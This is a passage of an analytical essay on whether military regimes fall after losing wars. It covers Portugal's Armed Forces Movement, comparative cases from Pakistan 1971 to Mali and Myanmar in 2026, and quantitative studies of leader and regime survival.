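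The officers went on planning even after the government withdrew the decree and raised salaries. If seniority and pay had been the main issue, these concessions should have broken up the movement or at least slowed it down. Manuel's suggestion that the officers rebelled to repeal the decree therefore cannot be the whole explanation. A stronger reason, which Duarte gives in *Os Militares Portugueses na Guiné-Bissau*, was that the government persisted with a war on three fronts that had no end in sight. Even officers who were neither Marxists nor democrats could want to stop fighting it.

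The decree mattered because it gave officers a reason to meet. Captains could discuss promotion more openly than a coup, and by the time they turned to politics they had contacts in most units. The government had issued the decree to relieve a shortage of officers caused by the war, so the officers' grievance over their careers also stemmed from the war. Political conviction was probably decisive only for a minority, but that minority wrote the programme and kept control of the organization after the coup.

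Caetano might have stayed in power if he had settled with the PAIGC earlier. According to MacQueen, he let Spínola explore negotiations but abandoned the attempt in 1972 because he feared Salazar's old supporters. The following year he rejected Spínola's proposal for a ceasefire and talks, because he thought it would set a precedent for Angola and Mozambique. A settlement in Guinea might have provoked a coup from the right, as Tomás had warned. By then Caetano probably had no safe policy, since he risked a coup by the generals if he ended the war and by the captains if he continued it.

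### The army divides after taking power

The MFA had agreed on little beyond overthrowing Caetano. Its programme promised a political solution to the wars without naming one, because any clear proposal would have split the conspirators. Before the coup, Spínola had struck out a passage recognizing the colonies' right to self-determination. In his first months as president he spoke privately of decolonizing over "a generation or so", while the captains wanted to leave at once. On 27 July he conceded the colonies' right to independence, and on 30 September he resigned.

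With Spínola gone, the officers turned on one another over divisions much deeper than the seniority dispute of 1973. Rato distinguishes five factions. Spínola's followers and a group of apolitical professionals wanted the army out of politics. Officers around the prime minister, General Vasco Gonçalves, worked closely with the Communist Party. Melo Antunes and other moderates wanted socialism with competing parties. The fifth faction gathered around Major Otelo Saraiva de Carvalho, who had planned the coup and now hoped for a revolution run by local assemblies. Manuel sorts the officers into four groups by the kind of state they wanted.

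The coup had also damaged the chain of command. In the first weeks, Spínola approved a purge of generals and admirals, removing men who might have helped him later. The captains kept the parallel network they had built for the coup, and MFA assemblies elected new chiefs of the army and air force. In March 1975, after Spínola's supporters attacked a Lisbon barracks, the radicals nationalized much of the economy and put military and political authority in a new Council of the Revolution. From then on, a faction's influence depended on how many units would fight for it.

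Voters gave the radicals little support. Turnout was almost 92 percent in the constituent assembly election of 25 April 1975, and the Socialists and two parties to their right won 72 percent of the vote. Some officers had asked citizens to cast blank ballots as a sign of trust in the MFA, and about 7 percent did so. Gonçalves said afterward that election results did not bind a revolution.

In the summer of 1975 soldiers formed clandestine political organizations in the barracks, and commanders could no longer rely on their orders being obeyed. When radical units rose on 25 November, the moderates and the professionals joined forces and defeated them. Rato interprets this as a response to the danger that the armed forces would collapse as an institution. Of the events in Portugal, this one best fits the theory that officers give up political ambitions to avoid fighting each other. But the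 danger came from eighteen months of revolutionary politics, not from the colonial wars, which had brought the officers into government and were over by November 1975.

### Eight years to leave politics

The Greek military chiefs gave up power within a day in July 1974, with their command of the army intact. Portugal's captains had to rebuild their army's chain of command before they could give up power, and many did not want to. Their programme had implied that the military would withdraw by early 1976. But in April 1975 they made the election conditional on the parties signing a pact that guaranteed the Armed Forces Movement (MFA) a political role for several years.

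In 1982 Argentina's junta sought much less from its politicians than the Portuguese officers had from theirs, and failed to get it. The Portuguese officers were in a far stronger position because they had ended a dictatorship and an unpopular war, while Argentina's commanders had started a war and lost it. The Portuguese officers often claimed that the revolution itself gave them a right to govern.

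A second pact, in February 1976, left government to the parties but kept the Council of the Revolution to guard the constitution and legislate on military affairs. General António Ramalho Eanes had commanded the winning side on 25 November and, as army chief of staff in the following months, had supported the abolition of the MFA's assemblies and the soldiers' committees. He became president in July, and the council also made him chief of the armed forces. He used both offices to restore the ordinary hierarchy and move political officers out of important commands. *Revolutionary versus reactionary*, a comparison of Portugal and Spain, finds that failed coups in both countries helped civilians tighten their control.

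No civilian headed the defence ministry until 1980. Two years later parliament revised the constitution and abolished the Council of the Revolution, which ended the officers' formal role in politics. A new defence law placed the armed forces under the government. Eanes vetoed it because he thought it gave the defence minister too much power, and parliament passed it again unchanged. Maxwell, whom Rato quotes, judged that civilians gained effective control only in the early 1990s.

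## Other military governments that lost wars, and what became of them

Argentina, Greece and Portugal are the usual examples because their governments fell. This makes them useful for studying how a defeat can bring down a government, but not for estimating how often that happens.

### Why three collapses prove little

In a hypothetical group of 100 military governments, 10 lose a war, and three of those 10 fall within two years. If 27 of the other 90 fall in the same period, the risk is 30 percent in both groups and defeat has made no difference. If only 9 of the 90 fall, defeat has tripled the risk. A historian who looks only at the three governments that lost and fell cannot tell which is the case.

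In a 1990 article on how researchers choose cases, Geddes used Latin America to test the sociologist Theda Skocpol's argument that foreign military pressure helps to cause social revolutions. Skocpol had based the argument mainly on France, Russia and China. Geddes found many defeats in Latin America that were not followed by revolution, as well as revolutions in countries that had not recently been defeated. Only Bolivia, which lost the Chaco War to Paraguay in 1935 and had a revolution in 1952, clearly fit the argument.

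A fair comparison needs to include defeated governments that survived and similar governments that did not lose a war. It should also set in advance how long after a defeat a collapse still counts, because almost every regime falls eventually. Somalia's ruler lost a war in 1978 and fell in 1991, which is hard to count as a prompt collapse.

A handful of well-known defeats cannot meet this standard, even if some of the regimes survived, so the share that fell is not a reliable estimate of how often defeat ends military rule. But one survivor disproves the claim that it always does, and several survivors may have something in common.

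### Pakistan, 1971

Pakistan is the closest match to Greece. General Yahya Khan took over from another military ruler, Ayub Khan, in 1969. The Awami League, the main party of East Pakistan, won a majority in the election of December 1970, and Yahya postponed the opening of the new parliament. In March 1971 the army began a campaign of mass killing in the east. India armed the guerrillas who resisted, and invaded after Pakistan bombed Indian airfields on 3 December. On 16 December Lieutenant General A. A. K. Niazi surrendered at Dhaka with about 90,000 people, most of them soldiers. Pakistan had lost the east, and with it more than half its population.

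Yahya meant to stay in office under a new constitution. Officers of an armoured division at Gujranwala demanded that he resign and threatened to move against him. When the army's chief of staff addressed officers at headquarters in Rawalpindi, they shouted him down. Lieutenant General Gul Hassan Khan and Air Marshal Rahim Khan then arranged for Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, whose party had won most of West Pakistan's seats, to take over. Bhutto became president on 20 December.

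In four days Pakistan's leader had fallen and military rule had ended. Yahya was culpable and vulnerable, and the generals faced a revolt from lower ranks if they kept him. They also had an elected politician to hand power to, whereas Argentina's officers had to organize an election first. The 2019 study of authoritarian breakdown classifies this collapse as violent, but the mass killing took place in the east before the surrender, and the transfer of power in Rawalpindi was bloodless.

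Within days Bhutto appointed a commission of inquiry under the chief justice, Hamoodur Rahman. It reported in 1972 and again in 1974, after the prisoners had come home. The commission recommended trials for Yahya and several other generals, and argued that years of administering martial law had corrupted senior officers and made them worse soldiers. If so, military rule helped cause the defeat that ended it, as purges of the army probably did in Greece. The judges were independent of the army, unlike the officers of Argentina's Rattenbach commission, but Bhutto had his own reasons to want the generals blamed, since he had deepened the crisis by refusing to attend the parliament elected in 1970 unless the Awami League first made concessions.

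Bhutto kept the report secret, and nobody stood trial. The army recovered and overthrew him in July 1977. Pakistan released the report after an Indian magazine published part of it in 2000.

### Egypt, 1967

Gamal Abdel Nasser, a former colonel, suffered a worse battlefield defeat than Galtieri but stayed in power. In May 1967 he expelled United Nations peacekeepers from Sinai and closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli shipping. Israel attacked on 5 June, destroyed most of Egypt's air force on the ground and took all of Sinai within days. On 9 June Nasser went on television, accepted responsibility and resigned. Huge crowds demanded that he stay, and he withdrew the resignation the next day. His party helped bring people out, but most historians think much of the support was real.

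Nasser did not fully control the army. His old friend Field Marshal Abdel Hakim Amer had run it as a personal power base since the 1950s and had defeated an attempt to curb him in 1962. Amer had also ordered the chaotic retreat from Sinai, which made him easy to blame. Nasser removed him and retired hundreds of officers. In August he arrested Amer, whose supporters were planning to restore him by force. Amer died in custody in September, by suicide according to the government.

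Egypt's defeat in 1967 did not bring down Nasser or his regime. It strengthened his hold on the army, because it discredited the one man there who could have replaced him. But when a court gave air force commanders light sentences in February 1968, workers and students protested in the streets, and Nasser ordered a retrial and promised reforms. He died in office in 1970.

### Somalia, 1978, and Uganda, 1979

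General Mohamed Siad Barre of Somalia sent his army into Ethiopia's Ogaden region in July 1977 to conquer an area where most people were Somali. The Soviet Union, which had armed Somalia, switched sides, and Cuban troops helped Ethiopia drive the Somali army out by March 1978. On 9 April a group of officers attempted a coup. Loyal troops put it down within a day, and in October the government executed 17 people.

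Many of the plotters belonged to one clan, the Majeerteen, so Barre could present the coup as that clan's bid for power. He punished the Majeerteen and gave more posts to his relatives and allied clans. This helped him stay in power for another thirteen years but gave other clans reason to take up arms. Rebels drove him out of Mogadishu in January 1991, and the state collapsed.

Idi Amin's military government in Uganda fell within months of invading Tanzania. In October 1978, after mutinies in his army, his troops invaded a strip of north-western Tanzania. Tanzanian forces drove them out and then advanced into Uganda alongside Ugandan exiles. Libya sent soldiers to help Amin, but Kampala fell in April 1979 and he fled abroad. Civilian exiles formed a government that depended on the Tanzanian army.

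Amin's regime collapsed because the Tanzanian army reached the capital. His own officers never removed him, even though the war was obviously reckless. The mutinies are a sign that his army was already breaking up, but it is impossible to tell whether it would have overthrown him if the Tanzanians had stopped at the border.

### Iraq, 1991

Saddam Hussein was a party politician who held a general's rank but had never been a regular officer, so Iraq was not under military rule even by the broadest definition. His case is still useful as a severe test of whether defeat brings down a government. An American-led coalition expelled his army from Kuwait in February 1991, and retreating soldiers helped start a revolt in Basra. Within weeks rebels had seized most of Iraq's provinces, in the Shia south and the Kurdish north.

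The coercion argument would predict this, up to a point. Defeated conscripts turned on Saddam, but much of the Republican Guard, his best-equipped force, had escaped from Kuwait and stayed loyal. It retook the cities, using helicopters that the ceasefire allowed Iraq to keep flying, and killed tens of thousands of people. Many Sunni officers disliked Saddam but feared a Shia revolution more. The rebels had no common command, and the coalition did not march on Baghdad.

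Saddam and his regime stayed in power. In 2003 the United States invaded again, this time to remove him, and his government fell within three weeks. Much had changed in between, but the ruler and his main enemy were the same, and the most important difference was that the United States now meant to take Baghdad.

### Burkina Faso, 2022

Burkina Faso's two coups in 2022 followed defeats by jihadist insurgents. In November 2021 fighters killed about fifty gendarmes at the Inata post, where the men had complained of running out of food. Lieutenant Colonel Paul-Henri Damiba overthrew the elected president, Roch Kaboré, in January 2022 and promised to do better against the insurgents. In late September insurgents attacked a supply convoy at Gaskindé. Days later Captain Ibrahim Traoré removed Damiba, saying he had done no better than Kaboré.

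Only the second coup removed a military ruler. One officer replaced another from the same movement, so the military stayed in power. Just Security's *Insurgent Offensive in Mali Exposes the Deficiencies of Junta-led Security* counts five takeovers in Mali and Burkina Faso since 2012 that soldiers justified by insecurity. Three removed elected presidents, one removed a civilian transitional government and one, Traoré's, removed an officer. The Sahel's coups are therefore better evidence that insurgencies endanger civilian governments than that they endanger juntas. They are also weak evidence of the plotters' motives, since a plotter with other ambitions would give the same justification.

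Traoré's record makes it doubtful that battlefield failure alone brings down military governments. allAfrica's *Burkina Faso* (2026) reports that on 4 July 2026 jihadists killed at least fifty soldiers and volunteer fighters in attacks across the country and looted several army camps. Yet Traoré was still president on 27 September, when he gave the press a long interview about his new strategy, according to Burkina24's *Burkina Faso : Le capitaine Ibrahim Traoré révèle les dessous* (2026).

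### Mali, 2026

Colonel Assimi Goïta, now a general, led coups in Mali in 2020 and 2021. His junta expelled French troops, hired Russian ones and captured the northern town of Kidal from Tuareg separatists in November 2023. Its position then got much worse as the al-Qaeda affiliate JNIM, from September 2025, blockaded fuel and food imports and attacked more than 130 tankers.

On 25 April 2026 the jihadist group JNIM and the separatist Azawad Liberation Front simultaneously attacked towns across Mali. A suicide bomber killed the defence minister, Sadio Camara, at his home in Kati, a garrison town near the capital. Mali's Russian partners negotiated their withdrawal from Kidal, and the public heard nothing from the military ruler, Assimi Goïta, for days. Chatham House's *Mali attacks show security cannot be delivered by military means alone* (2026) describes the offensive as an assault on the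 heart of the regime that exposed its weak intelligence networks.

Just Security judged that a palace coup or a mutiny by junior officers had become more likely, and compared Goïta's position to Damiba's. A month later, Nasr (2026) wrote in *Mali* that there was not yet enough political momentum for regime change. Nasr's judgment has held up better. On 6 October the army and its Russian allies re-entered Kidal without a fight. A rebel spokesman partly attributed the rebels' withdrawal to "the disproportionate use of aerial assets", according to the Associated Press' *Mali says its forces have retaken the northern rebel stronghold of Kidal* (2026). Hessoun (2026) reported in *Mali : Assimi Goïta réunit les chefs d'état-major et fixe ses priorités militaires* that Goïta, still head of state and supreme commander, met the service chiefs on 24 November to set military priorities.

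Mali's junta is far from winning its war. allAfrica's *Mali* (2026) reports that in September JNIM killed more than a hundred soldiers at Dioura, in the centre of the country, and captured dozens. allAfrica also reported that the group claimed three more attacks on army positions on 30 November. But in early December the junta and its leader were still in power.

Goïta may have survived for several reasons. The bomb killed the colleague whom Just Security calls his most visible competitor. The government had arrested dozens of soldiers, including two generals, over an alleged plot in August 2025, so some likely conspirators were already in prison. Nasr says Russia cares less about beating the jihadists than about preserving friendly military regimes. It is too early to know which of these mattered most.

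In neighbouring Niger, soldiers mutinied in Niamey on the night of 28 August the same year. The army put them down, and the ruling general, Abdourahamane Tiani, narrowly kept power. This account comes from a Burkinabè state newspaper that openly supports Tiani, and was carried by allAfrica.

### Myanmar since 2023

Myanmar's army seized power in February 2021, and its violence against protesters turned opposition into civil war. In October 2023 three ethnic armies launched a joint offensive in the north. By early 2024 the army had lost about fifty towns, according to the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, and soldiers were fleeing into three neighbouring countries. The institute noted that no regional command had fallen, but in August 2024 rebels took Lashio and the command based there.

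The commander-in-chief, Min Aung Hlaing, kept power throughout. The army still held the central cities, its arms factories and its air bases. Air strikes rose from 85 in 2021 to 1,228 in 2023, according to a Myanmar research group cited by the Lowy Institute. An air force can keep bombing when the infantry is demoralized, as long as it has pilots, fuel and runways. The junta also introduced conscription, which refilled the ranks but made them somewhat less loyal. According to a report quoted by the Council on Foreign Relations, more than 2,000 soldiers, police and conscripts defected, surrendered or were captured in the first nine months of 2025.

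China's role was probably just as important. The news agency UNB reports that China at first backed the rebel offensive, partly because of criminal networks on its border. It later withdrew that support and pressed the rebels to stop, and two of the three armies agreed to ceasefires. The BBC's *Myanmar's army is taking back territory with relentless air strikes* described the army's recovery in 2025. A conflict analyst told DW that many armed groups had gone from attacking to defending and were "losing one town after another".

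In 2026 Min Aung Hlaing became president, after elections that UN experts called neither free nor fair. The war had kept 102 townships from voting, according to Associated Press' *Myanmar President Details Future Strategy, Rejects ASEAN Peace Plan* (2026). He remained in charge of a military-backed government, so the military had not given up power. Its army was still gaining ground in November, when state media announced the capture of a resistance headquarters and ten other bases in the south, as ABC News' *Myanmar army seizes key resistance HQ and bases held by opposition* (2026) reports.

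### What the survivors had in common

| Case | Type of rule | Type of war | Culpable leader? | Loyal security forces? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pakistan, 1971 | Military regime with some personal rule | Lost to India, after civil war | Yes | No | Regime collapse and return to the barracks |
| Egypt, 1967 | Strongman with a rival in command of the army | Lost to Israel | Yes, with Amer | Mostly | Nasser stayed and purged the command |
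| Somalia, 1978 | Strongman | Lost to Ethiopia and Cuba | Yes | Mostly | Coup failed; Barre stayed until 1991 |
| Uganda, 1979 | Strongman | Lost to Tanzania | Yes | In part | Enemy removed Amin; regime collapse |
| Iraq, 1991 | Civilian dictator | Lost to a US-led coalition | Yes | Elite units yes, many conscripts no | Saddam stayed until 2003 |
| Burkina Faso, September 2022 | Military regime | Losing to insurgents | No, inherited the war | No | Leader removal; another officer took over |
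| Mali, 2026 | Military regime, increasingly personal | Lost ground to insurgents, regained some | Partly | Mostly | Goïta still in office |
| Myanmar, since 2023 | Military regime with a dominant leader | Lost ground to insurgents, regained some | Yes | Commanders yes, many conscripts no | Min Aung Hlaing still in office |

Leaders' vulnerability to removal from within explains who fell better than their culpability for the war does. All five who lost to another state had helped to bring on the war, yet three of them kept power. Yahya, like Galtieri and Ioannidis, depended on other generals and lost office within days. Barre and Saddam had built security forces around relatives and loyalists, and survived. Amin had the same kind of force, but it did not save him from a foreign army, which it was probably not designed to fight.

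The column on loyal forces needs careful reading because loyalty is easiest to recognize after soldiers have obeyed or rebelled, when it explains almost nothing. A proper test would use features visible before the war, such as whether the ruler had a separate guard, appointed relatives to command it, or could dismiss generals at will. Iraq clearly passes that test, but Egypt does not, because Amer had more influence over the army before the war than Nasser did.

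Some of the other explanations rest on a single case. Egypt was the only country where a crowd helped keep the defeated ruler in office. Pakistan's officers alone had a recently elected politician ready to take over, although Greece's generals found a near equivalent in Karamanlis. The idea that defeat can strengthen a ruler by removing his rival depends mainly on Egypt, with some support from Mali.

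### Losing to insurgents and losing to a state

Defeat by another state usually happens on a specific date, so officers all learn at once that the war is lost, which helps them act together. Insurgents tend to take one post at a time, so a government can put off a decision, as Portugal's did. When Mali's junta lost Kidal in April 2026, it could plausibly promise to return.

Handing over power during an insurgency is also different. After the fall of Dhaka, Pakistan's generals could give Bhutto a country with a ceasefire. Officers who leave during an insurgency hand over a war that is still going on, and they lack the protection that a foreign threat can give. An ambitious captain, however, can say that he would fight the same war better. Replacing one officer with another, as in Burkina Faso, is therefore a more natural result than civilian government.

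In a long insurgency, the link between blame for the war and loss of office is also weaker. Damiba lost office over a war he had not started, and Min Aung Hlaing stayed in power after making his far worse. Officers seem to judge a leader more by whether he is improving matters than by who began the fighting.

The two recent survivors, the military governments of Mali and Myanmar, had air power and a foreign protector, and their enemies were divided or had different aims. A ruler without those advantages might do worse. Mengistu Haile Mariam, the Ethiopian military ruler whose army beat Somalia in 1978, lost a major garrison to Eritrean rebels in 1988. Officers tried to overthrow him in May 1989 and failed. He had many of his best generals killed, the Soviet Union cut its support, and in May 1991 he fled as rebels closed in on Addis Ababa. Insurgents can therefore conquer a military government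 as a foreign army can, though they generally take longer. The rulers of Mali and Myanmar have survived heavy losses, but both countries were still at war in late 2026, so it is not yet known whether their governments will outlast the wars.

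## What the statistics on wars and rulers show

Pakistan's generals gave up power within days of a defeat while Egypt's ruler kept his, but a dozen well-known cases are not enough to show how much defeat adds to a government's usual risk of losing power. Several political scientists have tried to measure this by comparing leaders who lost wars with others who fought them, over many decades. Most of them counted all rulers, or all dictators, so their figures are only indirect evidence about military regimes.

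### A year after the war

In *Leaders and International Conflict* (2011), Chiozza and Goemans studied leaders who held office between 1919 and 2003 and recorded what had become of them a year after a war.

| Outcome of the war | Leaders | Still in office a year later | Out of office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victory | 45 | 40 (89%) | 5 |
| Draw | 55 | 49 (89%) | 6 |
| Defeat | 49 | 25 (51%) | 24 |

Rulers who lost were more than four times as likely as the others to be out of office. A gap this wide would arise by chance less than once in 100,000 samples. Of the 49 losers, 19 were in exile, in prison or dead, but about half were still governing.

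Leaders who drew a war did just as well as leaders who won. A draw therefore seems to do a ruler little harm, at least in the first year. This is not evidence about a war like Portugal's in Africa, which would count as a draw only once it had ended.

The count combines democratic leaders with dictators. If it includes leaders whom the victors removed, as the Allies did after the Second World War, it also overstates how often a defeated leader's own people remove him.

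Winners and losers may differ in other ways too, so Chiozza and Goemans also estimated a model of how long leaders last. It treats forcible removal and departure by the normal rules as competing risks and estimates each separately. At any given moment, a leader's risk of leaving in one of these ways is

baseline risk × country factor × exp(β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …)

Each *x* represents a circumstance, such as a defeat in war, and each *β* gives the strength of its effect. The hazard ratio for a defeat is exp(*β*), so a *β* of 1.31 would mean a ratio of about 3.7. The country factor averages 1 and is higher where leaders fall sooner than expected from their circumstances, so it would probably be high for Argentina, which has had many coups.

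The method assumes that the risk of forcible removal does not depend on the risk of a normal departure. That is doubtful for a junta, whose members may let a president retire because they would otherwise overthrow him. Chiozza and Goemans tested this assumption in two ways and concluded that it held in all but a handful of cases. But for one of the tests, their tables show 25 failures in 64 results, including one of the two for autocracies. That test splits the data at random, so its results can vary between runs, and the full set of leaders passed it. The failures are therefore a reason for caution mainly about the estimates that cover only autocracies.

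They also found no sign that the effect of a defeat grows or fades the longer a leader has been in office.

### Leaders whom others can remove

Sarah Croco and Jessica Weeks argued that earlier research had left out leaders' culpability for a war and their vulnerability to removal. In *War outcomes and leader tenure* (2016), they found that the result of a war affected how long culpable democratic leaders and culpable, vulnerable dictators stayed in office. It made no difference to dictators who were hard to remove, culpable or not. For a culpable and highly vulnerable dictator, losing an interstate war multiplied the risk of removal by 3.72.

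Vulnerability here means that a country's institutions expose its leader to removal, whether or not the military rules. A civilian dictator who answers to a party committee can be vulnerable. Nikita Khrushchev was, and his colleagues in the Soviet leadership voted him out in 1964. Idi Amin, a military strongman, was not vulnerable in this sense. The ratio of 3.72 therefore applies to juntas only to the extent that they resemble the other vulnerable dictatorships in the data.

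A hazard ratio multiplies the risk at each moment, so a yearly probability can't be multiplied by it directly. A ruler with a 15 percent chance of losing office in a year has an 85 percent chance of keeping it. With a hazard ratio of 3.72, his chance of keeping it falls to 0.85 raised to the power 3.72, or about 55 percent, and his chance of losing it rises to about 45 percent. Multiplying 15 by 3.72 would wrongly give 56 percent, and for a ruler whose risk was 30 percent it would give an impossible 112 percent.

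| Yearly risk without a defeat | With a hazard ratio of 2 | With a hazard ratio of 3.72 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 17% |
| 15% | 28% | 45% |
| 20% | 36% | 56% |

The leaders of military regimes normally face a 16 to 20 percent risk of losing office each year, so a ratio of 3.72 would give them a roughly even chance of surviving the year after a defeat. The 49 losers in Chiozza and Goemans's count fared about the same, but this may be a coincidence, since that group includes democrats and goes back to 1919.

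If the risk is spread evenly over twelve months, the same ratio implies only about a 5 percent chance of losing power in the first month. Galtieri resigned three days after the surrender in the Falklands, and Yahya Khan four days after the fall of Dhaka. Two cases prove little, but they suggest that the danger to a vulnerable leader is greatest in the first days and then declines, a change that a single hazard ratio averages out.

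The estimate also depends on very few people. Among culpable dictators who lost an interstate war, 5 of the 9 with high vulnerability lost office (56 percent), compared with 4 of the 18 with low vulnerability (22 percent). According to Fisher's exact test, a standard check for small samples, a gap at least this big would appear about one time in ten if vulnerability made no difference (*p* = 0.11). Most researchers would not accept that as firm evidence. If one of the five had stayed in office, that probability would have been nearly four in ten.

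Croco and Weeks's full model can detect an effect that the raw contrast between these 27 men cannot, because it also includes leaders who won or drew and how long each leader lasted. But no model can make up for the shortage of defeated juntas. The 3.72 is best taken as evidence that the effect is probably real, and as a poor guide to its exact size.

Of the three standard cases, only Argentina clearly belongs in a table of dictators who lost an interstate war. The Correlates of War project, whose lists of wars many political scientists use, treats the 1974 war over Cyprus as one between Turkey and Cyprus, so it does not count Greece's junta as having fought or lost. The project classes Portugal's colonial wars as wars between a state and a group outside the system of states, not as interstate wars.

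### Juntas, strongmen and other dictators

In *Regime Type, the Fate of Leaders, and War* (2010), Debs and Goemans found that types of dictator do not differ systematically in how much the outcome of a war affects their tenure. On this evidence, a general who loses a war is no more likely to lose office than a civilian dictator who loses one.

This seems to contradict Croco and Weeks, who found large differences among dictatorships, but the definitions could explain the disagreement. Debs and Goemans used the broad count of military rulers, and Geddes and colleagues calculate that about half of those are strongmen. If defeat multiplied a junta leader's risk by 3.7 and left a strongman's unchanged, the average for military dictators would be about 2.4. Civilian dictators are also a mixed group, since some answer to a party and others to nobody, so their average could easily be similar. Comparing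 the two averages would then show no difference, even if vulnerability mattered a great deal within each group.

Nobody has shown that this is the right explanation. A direct test would separate juntas from strongmen and compare how each fared after winning and losing wars. Geddes and colleagues suggest merging the broad and narrow data sets for this. The broad set records each country's ruler on 31 December and the narrow one on 1 January, so a researcher would also need to align the years. The harder problem is that the merged data would still include very few juntas that lost interstate wars.

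Researchers have a similar disagreement over democracies. Debs and Goemans concluded that a democratic leader's tenure depends relatively little on how a war ends, whereas Croco and Weeks found that the outcome does affect the tenure of culpable leaders. Both can again be right, because democracies often replace their leaders during a long war, and voters may forgive a successor who had no part in starting it. An average over all democratic leaders would then hide the punishment of those who took the country to war.

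Older work gives the vulnerability argument some independent support. In 1995 Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and Randolph Siverson found that defeat and heavy casualties endangered leaders of every kind, but that dictators with many years in office before the war ran a smaller risk. Such dictators have usually had time to get rid of the people who could remove them.

These studies are less independent than their number suggests. Chiozza and Goemans, and Debs and Goemans, both relied on Archigos, a dataset compiled by Goemans, Gleditsch and Chiozza. It records how leaders in 188 countries gained and lost power from 1875 to 2004 and what had happened to them a year later. Any mistake about why a particular general resigned would therefore appear in both studies. The studies also cover mostly the same defeats, because there have not been many.

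### Coups in the middle of a civil war

In *Who Punishes the Leader?*, Sudduth (2020) studied ongoing wars, using monthly data on 311 leaders of 79 countries that had civil wars between 1989 and 2015. Sudduth measured how badly a war was going by the average number of government deaths in battle over the previous year, and recorded every coup attempt, including failed ones.

There were 40 coup attempts, a risk of a little over 4 percent a year. Members of the leader's ruling coalition, such as ministers or members of a junta, led 20 of them, and middle- or low-ranking officers outside the coalition led the other 20. Curtis Bell and Sudduth had earlier found that an ongoing civil war makes a coup attempt about 82 percent more likely than in peacetime.

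Sudduth's main finding is that culpability affects who attacks a leader when a war goes badly. Culpable leaders tend to face attacks from outsiders, who do the fighting and can end the war without taking the blame for it. Insiders hold back because they helped to start the war, and any insider who takes over will inherit responsibility for losing it. Leaders who are not culpable face more danger from insiders because they are freer to make peace, and senior officers may object to terms that would give the rebels a share of the officers' power.

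Sierra Leone had a coup of each kind within four years. Joseph Momoh was president when rebels invaded in 1991. His soldiers were short of pay, training and weapons, and in April 1992 junior officers under Captain Valentine Strasser overthrew him. Strasser's junta could not defeat the rebels either, and began to look for a settlement. In January 1996 Strasser's deputy, Brigadier General Julius Maada Bio, removed him after a dispute over how to combine peace talks with elections, and then resumed the talks.

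Portugal's war falls outside Sudduth's period but fits the pattern well. Caetano inherited the war from Salazar and was politically tied to the decision to fight it, which makes him culpable by Sudduth's definition. Captains and majors overthrew him while most of the generals stood aside. The September 2022 coup in Burkina Faso fits less well. Damiba had not started the war, so the main threat should have come from his inner circle, but a captain removed him.

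Insiders in Argentina removed a culpable Galtieri, which looks like another exception, but they did so after the surrender. A successor would not have to go on losing the war, so the deterrent that Sudduth proposes was much weaker. A defeated leader's colleagues may therefore wait until the fighting has stopped before they act.

The evidence on military regimes is very thin. Only 5 of the 40 coup attempts took place in military regimes, compared with 16 in democracies, 13 under personalist rulers and 6 in party regimes. Sudduth used a regression designed for rare events, which corrects a known bias in the estimates, but 20 attempts of each kind are still few for a model with two measures of war performance and as many as eleven control variables.

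Sudduth also concluded that culpability affects who punishes a leader but not how likely punishment is. Prorok studied civil wars between 1980 and 2010 and found that culpable leaders are punished more often after a poor performance. The findings may differ partly because Sudduth counted only coup attempts during the fighting, while Prorok's argument concerns leaders who accept less than victory, many of whom would be punished when the war ends. A culpable leader who keeps fighting, as Min Aung Hlaing has done in Myanmar, postpones any such punishment and meanwhile appears no worse off than other leaders. If this is right, a study that stops at the end of the war will miss much of the punishment.

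Neither set of data reaches the coups in the Sahel since 2020 or Myanmar's current civil war.

### From a leader's fall to the end of a regime

The studies above measure when a ruler loses office, which may leave his regime intact. *War and the Fate of Regimes*, a 1992 article by Bueno de Mesquita, Siverson and Gary Woller, counts violent changes of regime that came from inside the country, among states that took part in international wars between 1816 and 1975. Losers were more likely than winners to have one. But this count leaves out cases where generals handed power to civilians without violence, as in Pakistan in 1971 and Greece in 1974, so it probably underestimates how often defeat ends military rule.

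Joonbum Bae's 2019 study of military regimes and their foreign rivals also counted only violent breakdowns. Bae's estimated yearly risks of such a breakdown would add up over ten years to about 6 percent for regimes with a rival and 45 percent for those without. This is compatible with the 1992 result because Bae measured the effect of having a rival, not of losing a war to one.

Military regimes also end differently from other dictatorships, with or without a war. Geddes and colleagues give these figures for 1946 to 2010.

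| | Military regimes | Dominant-party regimes | Personalist regimes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ended by force | about 43% | 64% | more than 90% |
| Followed by democracy | nearly 62% | less than 45% | about 36% |
| Rulers ran in the election that ended the regime | 19% | 83% | 78% |

Force includes invasion, popular uprising and insurgency. The chart of the same figures also includes coups, which matters for juntas because other officers are their most likely attackers. A regime counts as unforced if it ended in an election or because insiders changed the rules, so Argentina's would too, even though defeat had left the officers little choice. The 43 percent therefore does not measure how many military regimes fell because of a war.

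Military rulers usually leave power by holding an election in which they do not stand, and democracy usually follows. Argentina's officers did this in 1983, so defeat may explain when they left and on what terms, but the way they left was normal for a military regime.

Nearly all the unforced endings led to democracy. Unforced endings were about 57 percent of all endings, and 62 percent of all endings led to democracy, so only between an eighth and a quarter of the forced endings could have done so. A defeat that leads the officers to negotiate is therefore much more likely to lead to civilian rule than one that ends in conquest or revolt.

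Military regimes normally fail at a rate of about 13 percent a year, and their leaders lose office at a rate of 16 to 20 percent, so between two-thirds and four-fifths of the removals seem to coincide with the end of a regime. If a defeat raises the leader's risk to 45 percent and that share stays the same, the regime has about a one in three chance of ending within a year. This estimate is rough, because the background rates come from different sources. The share is probably lower after a defeat, when officers have an obvious reason to drop the leader and keep the regime, so one in three is closer to an upper limit than to a best guess. Even one in four would be about twice the normal risk.

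Treisman (2020), in *Democracy by mistake*, worked in the opposite direction, starting with 270 democratizations between 1800 and 2015 and looking for their causes. Across his eight definitions of democratization, foreign-policy failures by the old rulers contributed to between 14 and 25 percent of cases, with an average of 17 percent.

Treisman gives no separate figure for mishandled wars, and one cannot be worked out from these categories. Some of the foreign-policy failures had nothing to do with war. Kurmanbek Bakiyev of Kyrgyzstan, for example, provoked a neighbour into using propaganda and trade measures against him. Treisman also counts some military failures, the mishandling of insurgencies and foreign attacks, as domestic failures. The share for wars is probably somewhat below 17 percent, but that is a guess. Foreign blunders were more prominent before 1926 than since 1963, when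 rulers more often fell because they alienated the army, used too much violence or misjudged an election.

All 270 cases ended in some move towards democracy, so they cannot show how often a lost war leads to one. Treisman accepts this limit and makes no general causal claim.

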